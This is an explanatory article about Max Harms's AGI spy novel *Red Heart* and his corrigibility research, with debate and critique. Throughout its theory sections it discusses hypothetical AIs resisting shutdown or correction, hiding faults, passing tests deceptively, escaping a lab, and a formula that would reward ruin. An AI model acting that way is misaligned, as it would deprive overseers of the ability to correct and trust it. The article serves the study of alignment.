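# Red Heart: Max Harms's novel about a secret Chinese AI project and corrigibility

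## The author, the idea behind the book, and the story it tells

Max Harms, an AI researcher who also writes science fiction, published the spy thriller *Red Heart* on 3 November 2025. Its hero, Chen Bai, is a software engineer who left China years ago and returns as a spy for the CIA. His target is a secret government laboratory that has built Yunna, the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Harms wanted, among other things, to explain his research to readers outside the field, whom he once summed up as somebody's father-in-law.

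That research is on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. Harms uses "principal" to mean the person or group that an AI should serve and that has the right to correct it. A corrigible AI keeps its principal informed, in charge and able to change it or shut it down, even when the AI is more powerful than the principal. Harms proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only ultimate goal, an approach he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). The engineers in the novel use this approach to create Yunna.

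Harms has worked since 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), best known for its warnings that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Two of his colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Harms described his views as "pretty close" to theirs in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates recorded days after the novel came out, he said that ideally an international agreement would halt work on more capable AI to give researchers like him time to catch up. His parents homeschooled him for much of his childhood, he spent a few years at college without getting a degree, and he taught himself most of what he knows about AI.

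Harms was a novelist before he was a MIRI researcher. In 2014 he began *Crystal Society*, the first book of a trilogy about an android whose mind, unknown to its makers, has split into several AIs with competing goals. The narrator is one of these AIs, Face, which tries to win as much esteem from humans as possible. The trilogy ended in 2018. The CAST essays followed in 2024 and built on earlier work by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Elliott Thornley. *Red Heart* is his fourth novel and his first since those essays.

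Harms thinks fiction can reach people who wouldn't read technical research. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, the launch post he published under his online name, Raelifin, he pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast of the near future written partly as a story. He had met many laypeople who finished it but would never have got through a technical paper half as long. He complained that most recent novels about AI still treat the machine as a slightly odd human. He also acknowledged that a story can spread a falsehood as easily as a truth. For example, he once confidently told a stranger at a party that the Disney corporation does not own Disney World, a claim he had picked up from a science-fiction novel.

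### How the book came about

Harms began writing in late 2024, when he wanted to think harder about espionage around AI laboratories. His first version had a Chinese spy inside an American crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It bored him because the characters were "just a bunch of Bay Area nerds", as he told 80,000 Hours, and their working days were like his own. So he moved the project to China and made the spy an American agent.

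The switch required a lot of research. He read memoirs, histories, novels, and books on espionage and on daily life in China, and he had several Chinese readers go through the text before publication. He also noticed a connection between corrigibility and Confucianism, and he has said that a big part of the book came from it.

Real events caught up with the story as Harms wrote it, and he remembered thinking, "Reality's scooping me." The Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a model that rivalled American ones, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and Stargate, the huge American data-centre programme, became public.

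Harms had self-published the *Crystal Society* books with little promotion. He hoped for a wider audience for *Red Heart*, and in early 2025 he wrote to literary agents. Very few showed interest, and most gave no reason. Harms later wrote on the forum LessWrong that one agent had told him a white author with a book about China would struggle to find a publisher and would probably need a Chinese co-author. She optimistically estimated that the book could be in shops in 2027. Harms thought that was far too slow for a story about AI, and he published it himself.

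The ebook and paperback came out on the same day. The *Red Heart* (2025) listing on NetGalley, a site that supplies advance copies to reviewers, gives the ebook's length as 381 pages and its price as $9.99. The Bayesian Conspiracy (2025), a podcast that interviewed Harms that October, had already played the first five minutes of the audiobook, but the full recording came out after the launch. Apple Books' *Red Heart* (2026) entry dates it to 8 March 2026 and gives a running time of 12 hours and 4 minutes. The entry credits E.L. Bradford as the narrator, but the voices are synthetic. Harms directed a full cast of them using software from the company ElevenLabs. One listener on Goodreads, the book-review site, didn't realize that an AI was reading until the end credits.

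### An alternate China

The story departs from real history in about 2018, when the Chinese government recognises AGI as a military technology and decides that it must develop AGI before the West. It then puts large amounts of money and talent into one centralised, secret project. When the novel opens in October 2023, the project has overtaken every American laboratory.

Harms knew the date he chose was too early to be realistic. In the comments on *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, a LessWrong review, he explained that any novel about AI would soon become a period piece, and that he preferred to admit this from the start without distracting the reader. The reviewer had not noticed the date. Harms also said, when OpenAI's newest major model was GPT-5, that he had imagined Yunna to be about the size of a "GPT-6.5".

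Apart from the secret project, the novel's world differs little from the real 2025. The chatbots that the public uses seem to be much the same, according to Bayesian Investor's *Red Heart* (2025), a review on a blog about investing and AI. The reviewer attributed the project's lead to unusual diligence in applying many small efficiencies rather than to a single great invention. Harms puts more weight on the size of the state's investment. The two accounts are compatible, since a large, well-funded staff under central direction could be expected to find many small efficiencies.

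Harms considers only part of the novel's premise a plausible picture of China. He defends the spending as plausible because he thinks the Chinese state is far better than the American one at concentrating resources on a single aim. But he told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese Communist Party is neither excited enough about AGI nor worried enough about its safety to build a CAST agent, and he doubts that any secret project on this scale exists. He thinks Chinese policy aims to compete with the West as a fast follower. As a writer, he allows himself one contrived starting point and then works out what would happen next as realistically as he can. He also means the book as an attack on arms races, and he worries that some readers will come away wanting to take part in one.

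### The plot, including the ending

Anyone who would rather meet the story fresh should stop here.

Chen Bai grew up in China and hates the Party because corrupt authorities hurt a teacher he was fond of as a schoolboy. The CIA offers him a form of revenge. He is to return to China as an expert in AI alignment, get hired by the secret laboratory and pass its research to the Americans. Harms has said that the mission may also include sabotage.

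Bai's cover works, and he joins about a hundred young researchers deep in the mountains of Guizhou, a province in south-west China. The data centre, the offices and his apartment are all new. He has no contact with family or friends, works most of his waking hours, and weighs every remark before he makes it. His official duty is to make sure that the AI's values are the ones its makers intended. Some readers have pointed out to Harms that Bai is faking his own loyalty while checking whether the AI is faking hers.

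Bai expects to find a weapon but instead meets Yunna, who talks to him through an avatar and is already coherent and generally intelligent. He uses their short conversation to give her two intelligence tests, which Harms chose carefully. Language models from a few years before the book came out failed the first, though the best reasoning models of late 2025 could pass it. Every model Harms knew of when the book came out still failed the second.

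Yunna is pleasant company, but she does not keep secrets. In one scene, Bai lets slip something embarrassing and asks her not to tell her principal. She answers that she will tell, and that she will also report his attempt to hide it.

The fullest public account of the human characters' story is a Goodreads review that Srdjan wrote in December 2025. Three of Bai's colleagues matter most. The first is an autistic safety researcher who is better at the work than Bai. Bai has to manage this researcher, and the two later become friends. The second is the Party's ideological lead on the project, a clever and dangerous woman. Bai despises her ideology but falls for her and sleeps with her. The third is the project's director, who is stalling the Party's leaders while secretly shaping Yunna's training to make her loyal to him personally.

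The director's scheme connects the spy story to the alignment theory. A corrigible AI does what its principal wants, so the principal's identity is a valuable secret. The Party believes it is funding an AI that will answer to it, while the Americans have sent a spy to steal the research. In the publisher's description, Bai worries that both governments see Yunna as a mere tool, when he has come to think that she could bring peace.

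For the first half of the book he is careful. He slips his watchers, finds unsecured lines and relays what he learns to CIA headquarters. Near the middle he believes he will soon leave China, and the thought of the people he will leave behind troubles him. He stays, and from about this point he has to take real risks. The friend, the boss and the lover, who until then had been little more than tools to him, become people with views of their own. One of the more ideological characters defends a position by citing the Rectification of Names, the Confucian teaching that order depends on people and things living up to what they are called.

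The authorities take away Bai's friend, the safety researcher, whose outbursts have made him a liability, and Bai replaces him. This brings Bai closer to Yunna as she grows more capable, which Harms shows mostly through the new permissions her trainers give her. The staff come to rely on her for friendship and comfort as well as work, and it gets harder to imagine any of them switching her off. Towards the end, Bai spends most of his time talking to her, and she is the nearest thing he has to a best friend.

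According to Srdjan, Yunna has no hidden scheme behind the human ones, and the plot would run much the same way without her until the last few chapters. At this stage he was expecting a twist, and both of the possibilities he considered turn out to be wrong. He thought Yunna might have long known about the spy and be covering for him, which would explain the spy's run of luck, or that she might have arranged the friend's removal herself because Bai was easier to handle.

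The crisis builds around a visit by the Party's leadership to the laboratory. In the finale, Bai knocks out an armed soldier with martial arts, fights a running gun battle with the guards, and then, with Yunna's help, evades a tactical team for five or ten minutes. The story also includes drones, but they are primitive and the outcome does not depend on them.

The book ends quickly after that. Bai's point of view keeps the reader inside the complex until the very end, when Harms covers a period of global upheaval in a few pages and discloses some revelations he has been holding back. One Goodreads reader wished he had spread the revelations through the story.

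None of the reviewers says outright who commands Yunna on the last page. One, a friend of Harms who works in AI safety, reports that Harms avoids the two obvious endings for a novel about AGI, utopia and everyone's death. Another calls the ending "about as good as humanity can hope for". Bayesian Investor also mentions a "nice ending" and how much luck the characters need to reach it. Other descriptions are darker. The LessWrong review classes the book among doomsday scenarios and compares Yunna to a difficult enemy whom the hero could in theory beat, and one Goodreads reader praises its "rogue AI". But these remarks describe the whole novel, while the hopeful ones describe its ending, so the most likely reading is that humanity survives.

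A commenter under the LessWrong review found it realistic that Yunna's builders would believe, at the end, that they had probably made her corrigible, and guessed that they were about 80 per cent sure. The commenter added that other people shouldn't base their own confidence on that figure.

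## What Yunna is meant to show about corrigibility

Yunna's builders gave her a single goal to get around a problem that stumped MIRI's researchers in about 2014. Suppose someone tells an AI to make the world good, dislikes what it does and tries to turn it off. The AI can work out that it will do no more good once it is off, so it has a reason to stop the person. It also has a reason to stop people changing its goals, because it will achieve less of its current goal if its makers give it a different one. Neither reason depends on malice or a desire to live. Researchers call this kind of self-protection an instrumental drive, a tendency that helps with almost any goal and so arises without anyone asking for it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Harms compared it to wanting money, which helps both a coffee grower and a campaigner against factory farming.

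Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't help, because it then switches itself off immediately or frightens people into switching it off. MIRI wanted an AI that would work normally and not care whether anyone pressed the switch. Its researchers managed this in a toy problem, using a method Harms calls "somewhat contrived", and concluded that their solution was not robust.

Harms returned to the question in 2022 and 2023 and concluded that the trouble came from giving the AI another goal besides corrigibility. An AI that also cares about paperclips always has a reason to become less corrigible, since any correction might mean fewer paperclips. Replacing paperclips with human happiness doesn't help, because the AI would have just as much reason to resist being shut down. He therefore proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that it would lose nothing when its principal corrects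 it.

Harms thinks AI should eventually have good values and be trusted to act on them, but that human values are too intricate for anyone to get right at the first attempt. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he mentioned blue skies, lazy afternoons and humour as things people might leave out. A powerful AI with most of human morality could fill the future with the parts it had and lose the rest. Corrigibility is a simpler goal to give an AI, and it leaves moral judgement to people. *0. CAST* (2024), the overview of Harms's essays on the proposal, describes corrigibility as a single intuitive property that people can easily learn to imitate.

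None of this matters much while an AI is weak. Harms said in the debate that people could retrain GPT-5 because it couldn't stop them, and he called it correctable but not corrigible. The closest human equivalent he could offer for real corrigibility was a very good personal assistant, who brings the boss the relevant facts and lets the boss decide. Yunna has to remain that kind of assistant while she becomes more capable than the people she assists.

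### Why a corrigible AI would order lunch

Harms argues that an AI whose only goal is to stay correctable would still do useful work rather than just wait for corrections. In his example, a hungry man tells his AI that he made a mistake in building it. He designed it to be perfectly corrigible, but he really wanted it to be perfectly corrigible and also order him lunch. The AI now knows of a flaw in itself, and its goal is to help him fix its flaws. The easiest fix is to order lunch. Other instructions work the same way, so the AI obeys without having obedience as a goal.

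The story is a little too neat because a man could describe anything he wants as a fault in his AI, which is roughly Harms's point. For a corrigible AI, a flaw is whatever its principal would correct, and most orders involve correcting something.

Harms derives both honesty and caution from the principal's need to be able to correct the AI. A principal can't correct a mistake he hasn't heard about, so a corrigible AI volunteers information as well as answering questions. He also can't correct a drastic act that he didn't foresee and can't undo, so the AI checks with him first when the stakes are high. If he asks for coffee, the AI makes sure that the cup won't burn him and that nobody will be upset to lose it, then brings the coffee.

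Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has aimed for models that are helpful, harmless and honest. Harms objects that these virtues can conflict, as when helping someone would cause harm, and that the list doesn't establish which should take priority. He thinks a corrigible AI could resolve such conflicts by choosing the course that keeps its principal informed and in charge.

Liron Shapira, who moderated the debate, asked whether such an AI would protect its principal from dangers it hadn't caused. Harms said that it should jump in front of a car to save its principal, because a dead principal can't correct the AI's mistakes, but that it shouldn't lock him in a tower for his own safety. The test is whether the principal would welcome the action or demand to know what the AI was doing. This test is sensible, but the AI has to guess how the principal would react, and Harms conceded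 that his own understanding was imperfect.

### The remark Bai wanted to keep quiet

Yunna's behavior is clearest in a small scene where she tells Bai that she will report both his embarrassing remark and his request to hide it. *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* notes how far this departs from the manners people expect in a private conversation. Most friends would have kept quiet, and so would an AI that simply obeyed whoever was talking to it.

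Yunna refuses Bai's request because he works on her but isn't her principal, so he has no authority over her. She also decides to report the request without being asked. The remark he wants hidden may be trivial, but Bai is one of the people who shape her mind, and her principal would want to know that he asks her to hide things. If she left that out, the principal would understand his own project a little less well. She also tells Bai that she will report the request. Harms's definition of corrigibility protects only the principal from deception, so it doesn't obviously require her to warn Bai.

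Harms used a similar case to explain to 80,000 Hours why obedience isn't enough. A principal orders an AI to shut down so that he can modify it, but he doesn't know that a spy in the server room is waiting to tamper with it. An obedient AI shuts down at once, while a corrigible AI first warns him about the spy but still shuts down.

In both cases the principal lacks a fact and doesn't know to ask for it. But the server-room story is told from the side of the man giving the order, while *Red Heart* follows the spy. Bai's mission may include sabotage, and the AI he talks to every day would report him for much less, so he can't confide in her even if he grows fond of her. Corrigibility sounds reassuring in the interview, but the novel shows it from the point of view of someone it threatens.

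It is harder to say how long a warning may delay a shutdown. In another of Harms's examples, the captain of a spaceship tells its AI to deactivate while the AI is partway through maintenance on the life-support system. The AI points this out and offers to put the system back together first, which means staying on for a while despite the order. Harms counts this as true corrigibility, though an AI that wanted an excuse to stay on could say the same thing.

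Other details of the novel also fit the theory. Yunna gains power as a corrigible AI should, by waiting for her trainers to grant it. The humans argue about morality among themselves, and somebody on such a project has to, because the AI isn't there to make moral judgements. One commenter under the LessWrong review ridiculed one of these conversations, a heart-to-heart about moral philosophy with a Party boss, as wildly unrealistic.

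Yunna's goal concerns her relationship with a particular person or group, whereas most goals that people imagine for an AI concern the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips in it. The character who cites the Rectification of Names, the Confucian principle that people must live up to what they are called, could be describing her.

*A review of Red Heart, the new alignment novel by Max Harms*, written by a friend of Harms's in AI safety, found Yunna believable largely because she was so much like a human. The compliment is awkward because Harms has complained that other novelists' AIs are slightly odd humans. Her likeness to a human may also help explain Bai's feelings about her. According to the publisher's blurb, he has to choose between his homeland, the Westerners who offer him revenge, and the machine that promises to heal him and society. But Harms describes a corrigible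 AI as one that thinks of itself as a means to its principal's ends. If her training worked, Yunna would agree with the two governments, and not with Bai, that she is a mere tool.

### The hope in a near miss

Trainers might show a model recordings of an agent with its principal, ask it to predict what the agent will do next, and reward predictions that match corrigible behaviour. They would then have to test it in situations where it could really misbehave, since a model can learn to say it is corrigible without being so. Even then, Harms expects a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to the intended ones but not the same. It might care mostly about corrigibility and a little about staying switched on, or about making people happy.

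If training gives an AI a slightly wrong goal, the AI will usually try to keep it. An AI that cares 60 per cent about paperclips and 40 per cent about staples may decide to make only paperclips, but it will protect its liking for staples in case they turn out to be easier to make. Corrigibility is unusual because it includes wanting people to fix one's faults. A mostly corrigible AI could look through its training data and tell its makers which cases they had missed. They could then retrain it and check again.

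Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Harms for 80,000 Hours, compared other approaches to balancing a ball on a hilltop and corrigibility to dropping it into a valley. Harms adjusted the picture to a mostly flat map on which every point is a possible set of goals. On the flat parts, an AI stays wherever training puts it because it protects the goals it has. Around corrigibility the ground slopes inwards, and the AI moves down the slope as people correct it. Harms calls this region an attractor basin, an idea he also found in Paul Christiano's earlier writing. He hopes that the AI will help people, but they could also leave it switched off and study it for centuries.

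Wiblin asked why a partly corrigible AI wouldn't decide that it was corrigible enough and sabotage further work. Harms agreed that it would feel that pressure, but pointed out that sabotage is itself incorrigible. He imagined an AI that is 99 per cent corrigible and 1 per cent devoted to paperclips, for which escaping the laboratory to make paperclips would be very good by the paperclip part's standards and very bad by the corrigible part's. When Wiblin asked how anyone could know which part would win, Harms answered, "You don't." He called the project extremely dangerous, said that anyone pursuing it was threatening every person and animal on Earth, and did not recommend it.

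The percentages make the bet look safer than it is. Even a small desire for paperclips can have a large effect if acting on it could gain the AI a whole world of them. Harms fears that instrumental drives will prove stronger than the pull of the basin, so that the AI removes its corrigibility to pursue other goals. *0. CAST* leaves open which would be stronger. His hope also depends on the AI being at about human level, or barely above it, while people correct it. Wiblin's episode notes date the interview to 19 October 2025, a month before Harms published doubts about the basin image itself.

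*Red Heart* skips much of this early stage, when Yunna's makers could still out-think her and a near miss would have been easiest to catch. Harms's friend would have liked to see more of how she developed from something like ChatGPT.

### Who gives the orders

A corrigible AI has no morals of its own, so it would not refuse a request on moral grounds. If its principal asked for a biological weapon, Harms expects it would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences and then build the weapon. He told 80,000 Hours that people should definitely worry about this.

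The director exploits this weakness when he schemes to replace the Party as Yunna's principal. Harms has considered an innocent version of the same problem, in which an AI should answer to three people jointly but mistakes one of them, Alice, for its only principal. He hopes that Alice would tell it to shut down so that everyone could fix the mistake. The director, who caused the mistake, doesn't want it fixed. The attractor basin wouldn't help the Party either, because an AI that takes the director for its principal reports to him and accepts his corrections, and better training would only strengthen his control over it. Harms considers identifying the principal one of the weaker points of his strategy.

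Peter McCluskey, a blogger who read the novel mainly for its treatment of corrigibility, found its discussion of how hard it is to make an AI corrigible to several people frustratingly brief. He complained that the story implies, without much justification, that humanity may have to give up on letting large numbers of people influence the leading AI. The omission matters because several principals can give conflicting orders, and an AI with no values of its own can't decide between them on the merits. Having a single principal avoids the conflict but gives that person enormous power.

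McCluskey doesn't claim to know who should be in charge. He thinks it would be enough if competent people who aren't villains ran most of the leading laboratories and agreed to share power. A commenter on *0. CAST* also worried about concentrated power. The commenter suggested that if there are many powerful AIs and alignment is not too hard, the world might do better with AIs trained on a written constitution, as Anthropic trains Claude.

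Part of Harms's answer is that the people who use an AI need not be its principal. A company could be the principal and instruct the AI to help its customers. If a customer asked for a bioweapon, the AI would refuse, because the weapon could kill the people the AI works for. A request for help with a vaccine research laboratory would be harder, since the same equipment could make a weapon, and Harms would have the AI consult the company's staff. A customer also couldn't take command by typing that he was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because a sophisticated AI would treat the claim as evidence about who was typing and stay sceptical. These rules protect the public from a malicious customer, but they don't protect anyone from the company. If the principal were all of humanity, the distinction between users and principal would disappear.

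Harms has imagined the principal as a group of about five people whom various governments choose for their wisdom, benevolence and stability. The AI would answer to their consensus, and courts and similar institutions would handle their disputes. If no trustworthy principal exists, he would abandon corrigibility. But he thinks misuse is a well-understood problem that humanity can solve if it cares enough, and he is more afraid of an AI with subtly wrong goals. When Wiblin said that a corrigible AI would need careful governance to prevent a human power grab, Harms agreed that the world has to solve both problems.

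Yunna's project has no such safeguards. It is secret, and the director deceives the only people who could overrule him. On Harms's theory, a corrigible AI would not help Bai out of fondness or because it believed he deserved to live. So when Yunna helps him in the finale, either her principal wanted him to get away, or would have wanted it, or she is almost, but not fully, corrigible.

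## The case against: whether an AI like Yunna could be built

Taylor Lunt liked Yunna as a character but doubted that anyone could build her. In *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, Lunt treated corrigibility as one specific value among many. To Lunt, instilling it in an AI seemed as hard as instilling any other value, which nobody knows how to do. Lunt had no idea how researchers would manage it in the next few decades with anything like current techniques.

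Peter McCluskey replied in the comments that AI companies plainly know how to instil some goals. He also thought Lunt had missed the point of making corrigibility the AI's only top-level goal. He argued that if training leaves stray motives behind, the motives that favour corrigibility will work to overcome them. Lunt answered that this doesn't help if nobody knows how to make any part of the AI want corrigibility.

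That answer is fair, but Harms also has an argument against Lunt's original, stronger claim. His essays list more than thirty traits people would want in a corrigible AI, such as honesty and not acting too fast for humans to keep up. In the debate that Shapira moderated, he compared training these traits one at a time to building a ship from a list of parts. The list might include a mast and a watertight hull but nothing to keep the ship from capsizing. A builder who understood seaworthiness could work out what was missing. Harms hopes that an AI would similarly learn the single idea behind the thirty traits. If he is right, corrigibility is easier to teach than human morality, though it may still be too hard for today's methods. He doesn't think those methods could produce even "SleepyBot", his name for an AI that wants only to switch itself off.

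### Gillen's objection to patching

Jeremy Gillen, Harms's opponent in the debate, was a research fellow at MIRI until 2024, and the two agree about most things. If companies keep working towards superintelligence, Harms puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 80 to 95 per cent and Gillen at 90 to 99. Gillen called corrigibility "a really good target" and would choose it over human values, because making an AI corrigible would leave people more room for mistakes elsewhere.

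Gillen objects to Harms's proposed route to corrigibility, in which engineers look for ways the AI isn't corrigible, patch them and look again. He thinks they would stop being able to find flaws long before they had fixed them all. Gillen's internet connection failed for much of the debate, so Shapira argued his side from notes. Gillen made the case at length on 6 December 2025 in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*.

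He asks the reader to imagine a builder who tests a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, then must promise the customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests on the lake reveal leaks and drag, but the ship will still be lost if the builder fixes only those problems. The tests don't reveal what a storm does to rusted bolts, so the builder has to work that out from a theory of waves, metal and salt.

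For an AI, the lake is the laboratory, where it has little power and hasn't thought much about itself. The storm comes after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does. Gillen uses human psychology to suggest what might go wrong by then. A person may behave well out of habit and drop the habit after examining it, or may behave well by imagining a mentor's disapproval, which stops working once they know the mentor's blind spots. An AI with a fault of this kind could pass every test in the laboratory. It also couldn't warn its makers, as Harms's plan relies on it to do, because it wouldn't have discovered the fault either.

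The easiest way to stop an AI from misbehaving is to add training examples that penalise the behaviour, but this kind of patching can make matters worse. When the behaviour goes away, nobody can tell whether its cause has gone too or the AI has merely learned to pass the test. Gillen doubts that continued testing would solve this as the AI grows more capable, because he expects an AI that is better at research than people to recognise a test. He also doubts that engineers could rely on reading the reasoning the AI writes out before acting, because he doesn't expect a motive it hasn't yet discovered to appear there. He concludes that the method is "near guaranteed to fail".

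One commenter asked why there would be no middle period in which the AI has begun to notice a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen but thought the AI would make most such discoveries quickly. He also accepted the gradual loss of religious faith as a decent analogy, with the engineers in the role of a pastor trying to catch the doubts in time. An AI like Yunna may therefore still be possible, depending on how fast an AI would change its mind about its own goals. Gillen could offer only analogies on that point.

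### What Harms said in reply

In the debate, Harms described how patching could fail. The engineers notice something odd and the AI duly shuts down, but nobody can find the cause, and the training examples they add only hide it. He argued, though, that other targets are worse than corrigibility. Trainers who aim for SleepyBot might get an AI that wants never to be switched on again, and it may take over the world to make sure of that. Other near misses might go to sleep, which is harmless but doesn't help anyone build a better AI. An AI that falls slightly short of corrigibility might instead show its makers how somebody could trick it into misbehaving, and suggest that they fix it.

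Shapira found part of this too convenient. MIRI had failed to solve shutdown alone, and Harms was proposing to solve a bigger problem that would take care of shutdown too. Harms thinks MIRI was trying to make an animal by growing each organ separately and stitching them together. He replied that an AI indifferent to being switched off has no reason to build that indifference into its successor. A corrigible AI would pass corrigibility on, because a successor without it might take control away from the principal. This argument addresses the problem of successors only for an AI that is already corrigible.

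Gillen came back near the end to question whether corrigibility is simple in the sense that matters for training. Many goals can fit the same training data, and the tendencies of the training process determine which one the AI ends up with. A goal that people find simple may not be one that training tends to produce. Harms answered that corrigibility is at least simpler than human morality, and that goals simpler than corrigibility, such as making as much diamond as possible, would kill everyone. That is a reason to prefer corrigibility to the alternatives, but it doesn't show that training would tend to produce it.

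Harms claimed little more than that preference. He said that even if he persuaded Anthropic and Facebook to aim for corrigibility, he would expect things to go about as badly as before. He thought he might begin to feel hopeful after perhaps a hundred breakthroughs as big as his own.

### The odds for Yunna

Shortly before the novel came out, Harms posted *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth was sure that trial and error with current methods could not produce a corrigible AI such as Yunna, while Harms thought it would probably fail but might work.

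Harms took Yunna as his starting point. She is a language model with about 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and she can run as thousands of copies that share notes. Harms likened her to a thousand fast-thinking people with IQs of 150. For the sake of argument, he gave her makers every advantage. They check each training example three times, specialists study how her mind works, and her principal is a cautious man of impeccable character whom Harms calls Prince.

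He then estimated the chance that each of three dangers would ruin the project: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in her abilities, 50 per cent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent for her makers' confusion about what corrigibility is. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. Harms described this as thinking out loud. The project in the novel would presumably do worse, since its director falls short of Prince.

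By the end of the book, Yunna's builders have watched her behave well for a long time, so they have reason to be more confident than Harms was at the outset. Whether they should be as confident as the 80 per cent McCluskey guessed depends on how much good behaviour proves.

Wentworth thinks it proves very little. Training rewards what Yunna writes and doesn't directly control how she thinks, so she might score better by writing a convincing account of searching her own mind for faults than by actually searching it. He points out that today's models, like people, often settle on an answer and then invent the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

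Harms compared Yunna to a student learning algebra. If the student solves harder and harder problems with no chance to cheat, a teacher can eventually conclude that the student understands algebra. Harms admitted that motives are harder to test than abilities, especially in someone who knows they are being watched. But he thought testers could sometimes convince an AI that nobody was watching, and could run crude checks on its internal workings. A commenter on his post replied that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore the easy measurement. This is too strong as a general rule, because a failed test would still be informative. The objection is more convincing when a test is passed, and passed tests are all that Yunna's builders would have.

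### The formula that rewarded ruin

About two weeks after the novel came out, Harms published a list of serious flaws in CAST. He credited conversations with Gillen, Wentworth and a third researcher, apologised to anyone he had misled, and added warnings to his original essays.

The most startling flaw was in his mathematics. Harms had tried to define corrigibility as maximising the principal's power, and he measured power by how much the outcome depends on what the principal chooses to do. If a person's actions fully reveal the values behind them, and the AI is strong enough to bring about any outcome it likes, his formula simplifies to the average of

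v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

Here v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from the range a person might hold. The person really holds v′. The AI's policy, f, takes the person's real values as its first input and the values their actions express as its second, and gives the outcome the AI brings about. The v outside the brackets scores that outcome by the standards of v.

In the first half of the formula, the person acts as if they held v, and v scores the result. In the second half, the person acts on their real values, and v scores that result too. Harms subtracted the second half as a baseline, so that a person whose choices made no difference would have zero power. He expected an AI that maximised the formula to do whatever people requested through their actions.

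A small example, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Harms, shows why it wouldn't. Suppose there are only two possible sets of values, equally likely. Under each set, the best outcome scores 1, the other set's best outcome scores 0 and the ruin of everything scores −10. One AI always obeys. Another obeys when the person's actions don't match their real values and ruins everything when they do.

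| | AI that always obeys | AI that ruins everything on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and real values differ (half of cases) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Actions and real values match (half of cases) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The destructive AI scores eleven times as high. When actions and values match, the two halves of the formula cancel out, so ruin doesn't lower the AI's score. When they differ, the threat of ruin greatly lowers the baseline, so obedience scores much better by comparison. But real people mostly act on the values they have, so in real use the two would match and the AI would ruin everything.

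The obvious fix is to drop the subtraction. In the example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the destructive one −4.5, so the obedient AI correctly ranks higher. But Harms saw that an AI unsure of the principal's wishes might then gather power until they became clear, since power is useful for most of the things the principal could want. He also tried a more elaborate version that kept the subtraction, but didn't think it captured what power means. He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. None of the researchers who read his work had pointed out the mistake, and as far as he knew, nobody else at MIRI had seriously checked the formula.

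Yunna's makers train her on examples of corrigible behaviour and never give her the formula, so the mistake doesn't show that she would ruin the world. But it weakens the case that corrigibility is a simple idea, because a simple idea ought to be easier to write down, and Harms's best attempt described something monstrous.

### The basin and the missing warnings

Harms also came to take much less comfort in the idea of an attractor basin, because Gillen persuaded him that the image hides how brittle the process is. In the basin, AIs are close together if they behave about equally corrigibly. But engineers change an AI's parameters or design, and a small change to either can alter its behaviour enormously.

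Harms illustrated how much the two maps could differ by supposing that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. An AI might then seem to be almost at the bottom of the valley, even though reaching it would require starting again with a different kind of machine. His more everyday example, in the debate, was that a model's average error can fall smoothly during training while its abilities change abruptly, so that it can suddenly multiply three-digit numbers when it couldn't the day before.

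One commenter didn't think this was fatal, since engineers who made a large change could take care to land in the basin again. Someone replied by asking how the engineers would know whether they had.

The last flaw on Harms's list was that warning signs may disappear before the faults behind them do, which is close to Gillen's argument about the ship. Harms gave the example of a mechanic who swaps parts in a grinding engine until the noise stops. The mechanic can then test the engine to see whether it works. Nobody can safely do that with an AGI, so its makers would need a theory good enough to predict how it will behave under strain. Harms now expects that without such a theory, they will run out of visible problems early and end up with an AI that looks increasingly safe but isn't.

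A commenter on his essays regarded this as a criticism of current ways of training and checking AI, not of CAST. The commenter is partly right, because missing warnings would be just as dangerous in an AI trained to be kind. But they would weaken the case for CAST more, since its main advantage over training an AI to be kind was that people would be able to notice and correct their mistakes.

Another commenter was somewhat optimistic about a less ambitious plan: use corrigible AIs for limited work, such as biotechnology, and never rely on them to stay corrigible as they became vastly more intelligent. The commenter estimated a 10 to 75 per cent chance of making a corrigible AI about as capable as an exceptionally brilliant human, but admitted to not having thought much about the figure.

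Harms kept his central proposal that corrigibility is a better target than human values and should be an AI's only goal. He still thinks it would almost certainly be wiser to wait before building such an AI. He also remained happy with *Red Heart*, including its portrayal of an AI built on CAST.

### Tests so far

Experiments could settle some of this, but hardly anyone had tried them when the novel came out. In October 2025, Harms knew of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested CAST in practice, according to Wiblin's notes on their interview.

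He has proposed a test that doesn't require building a new AI. Researchers would describe a situation to many people, or to many AI models, and ask what a perfectly corrigible agent would do. Near-universal agreement would suggest that corrigibility is one natural idea, while widely varying answers would suggest that it might be several ideas that share a name. The test would be cheap and would bear directly on Harms's claim that corrigibility is simple. It wouldn't address Gillen's doubt that the ideas people find simple are also simple for an AI to learn through training.

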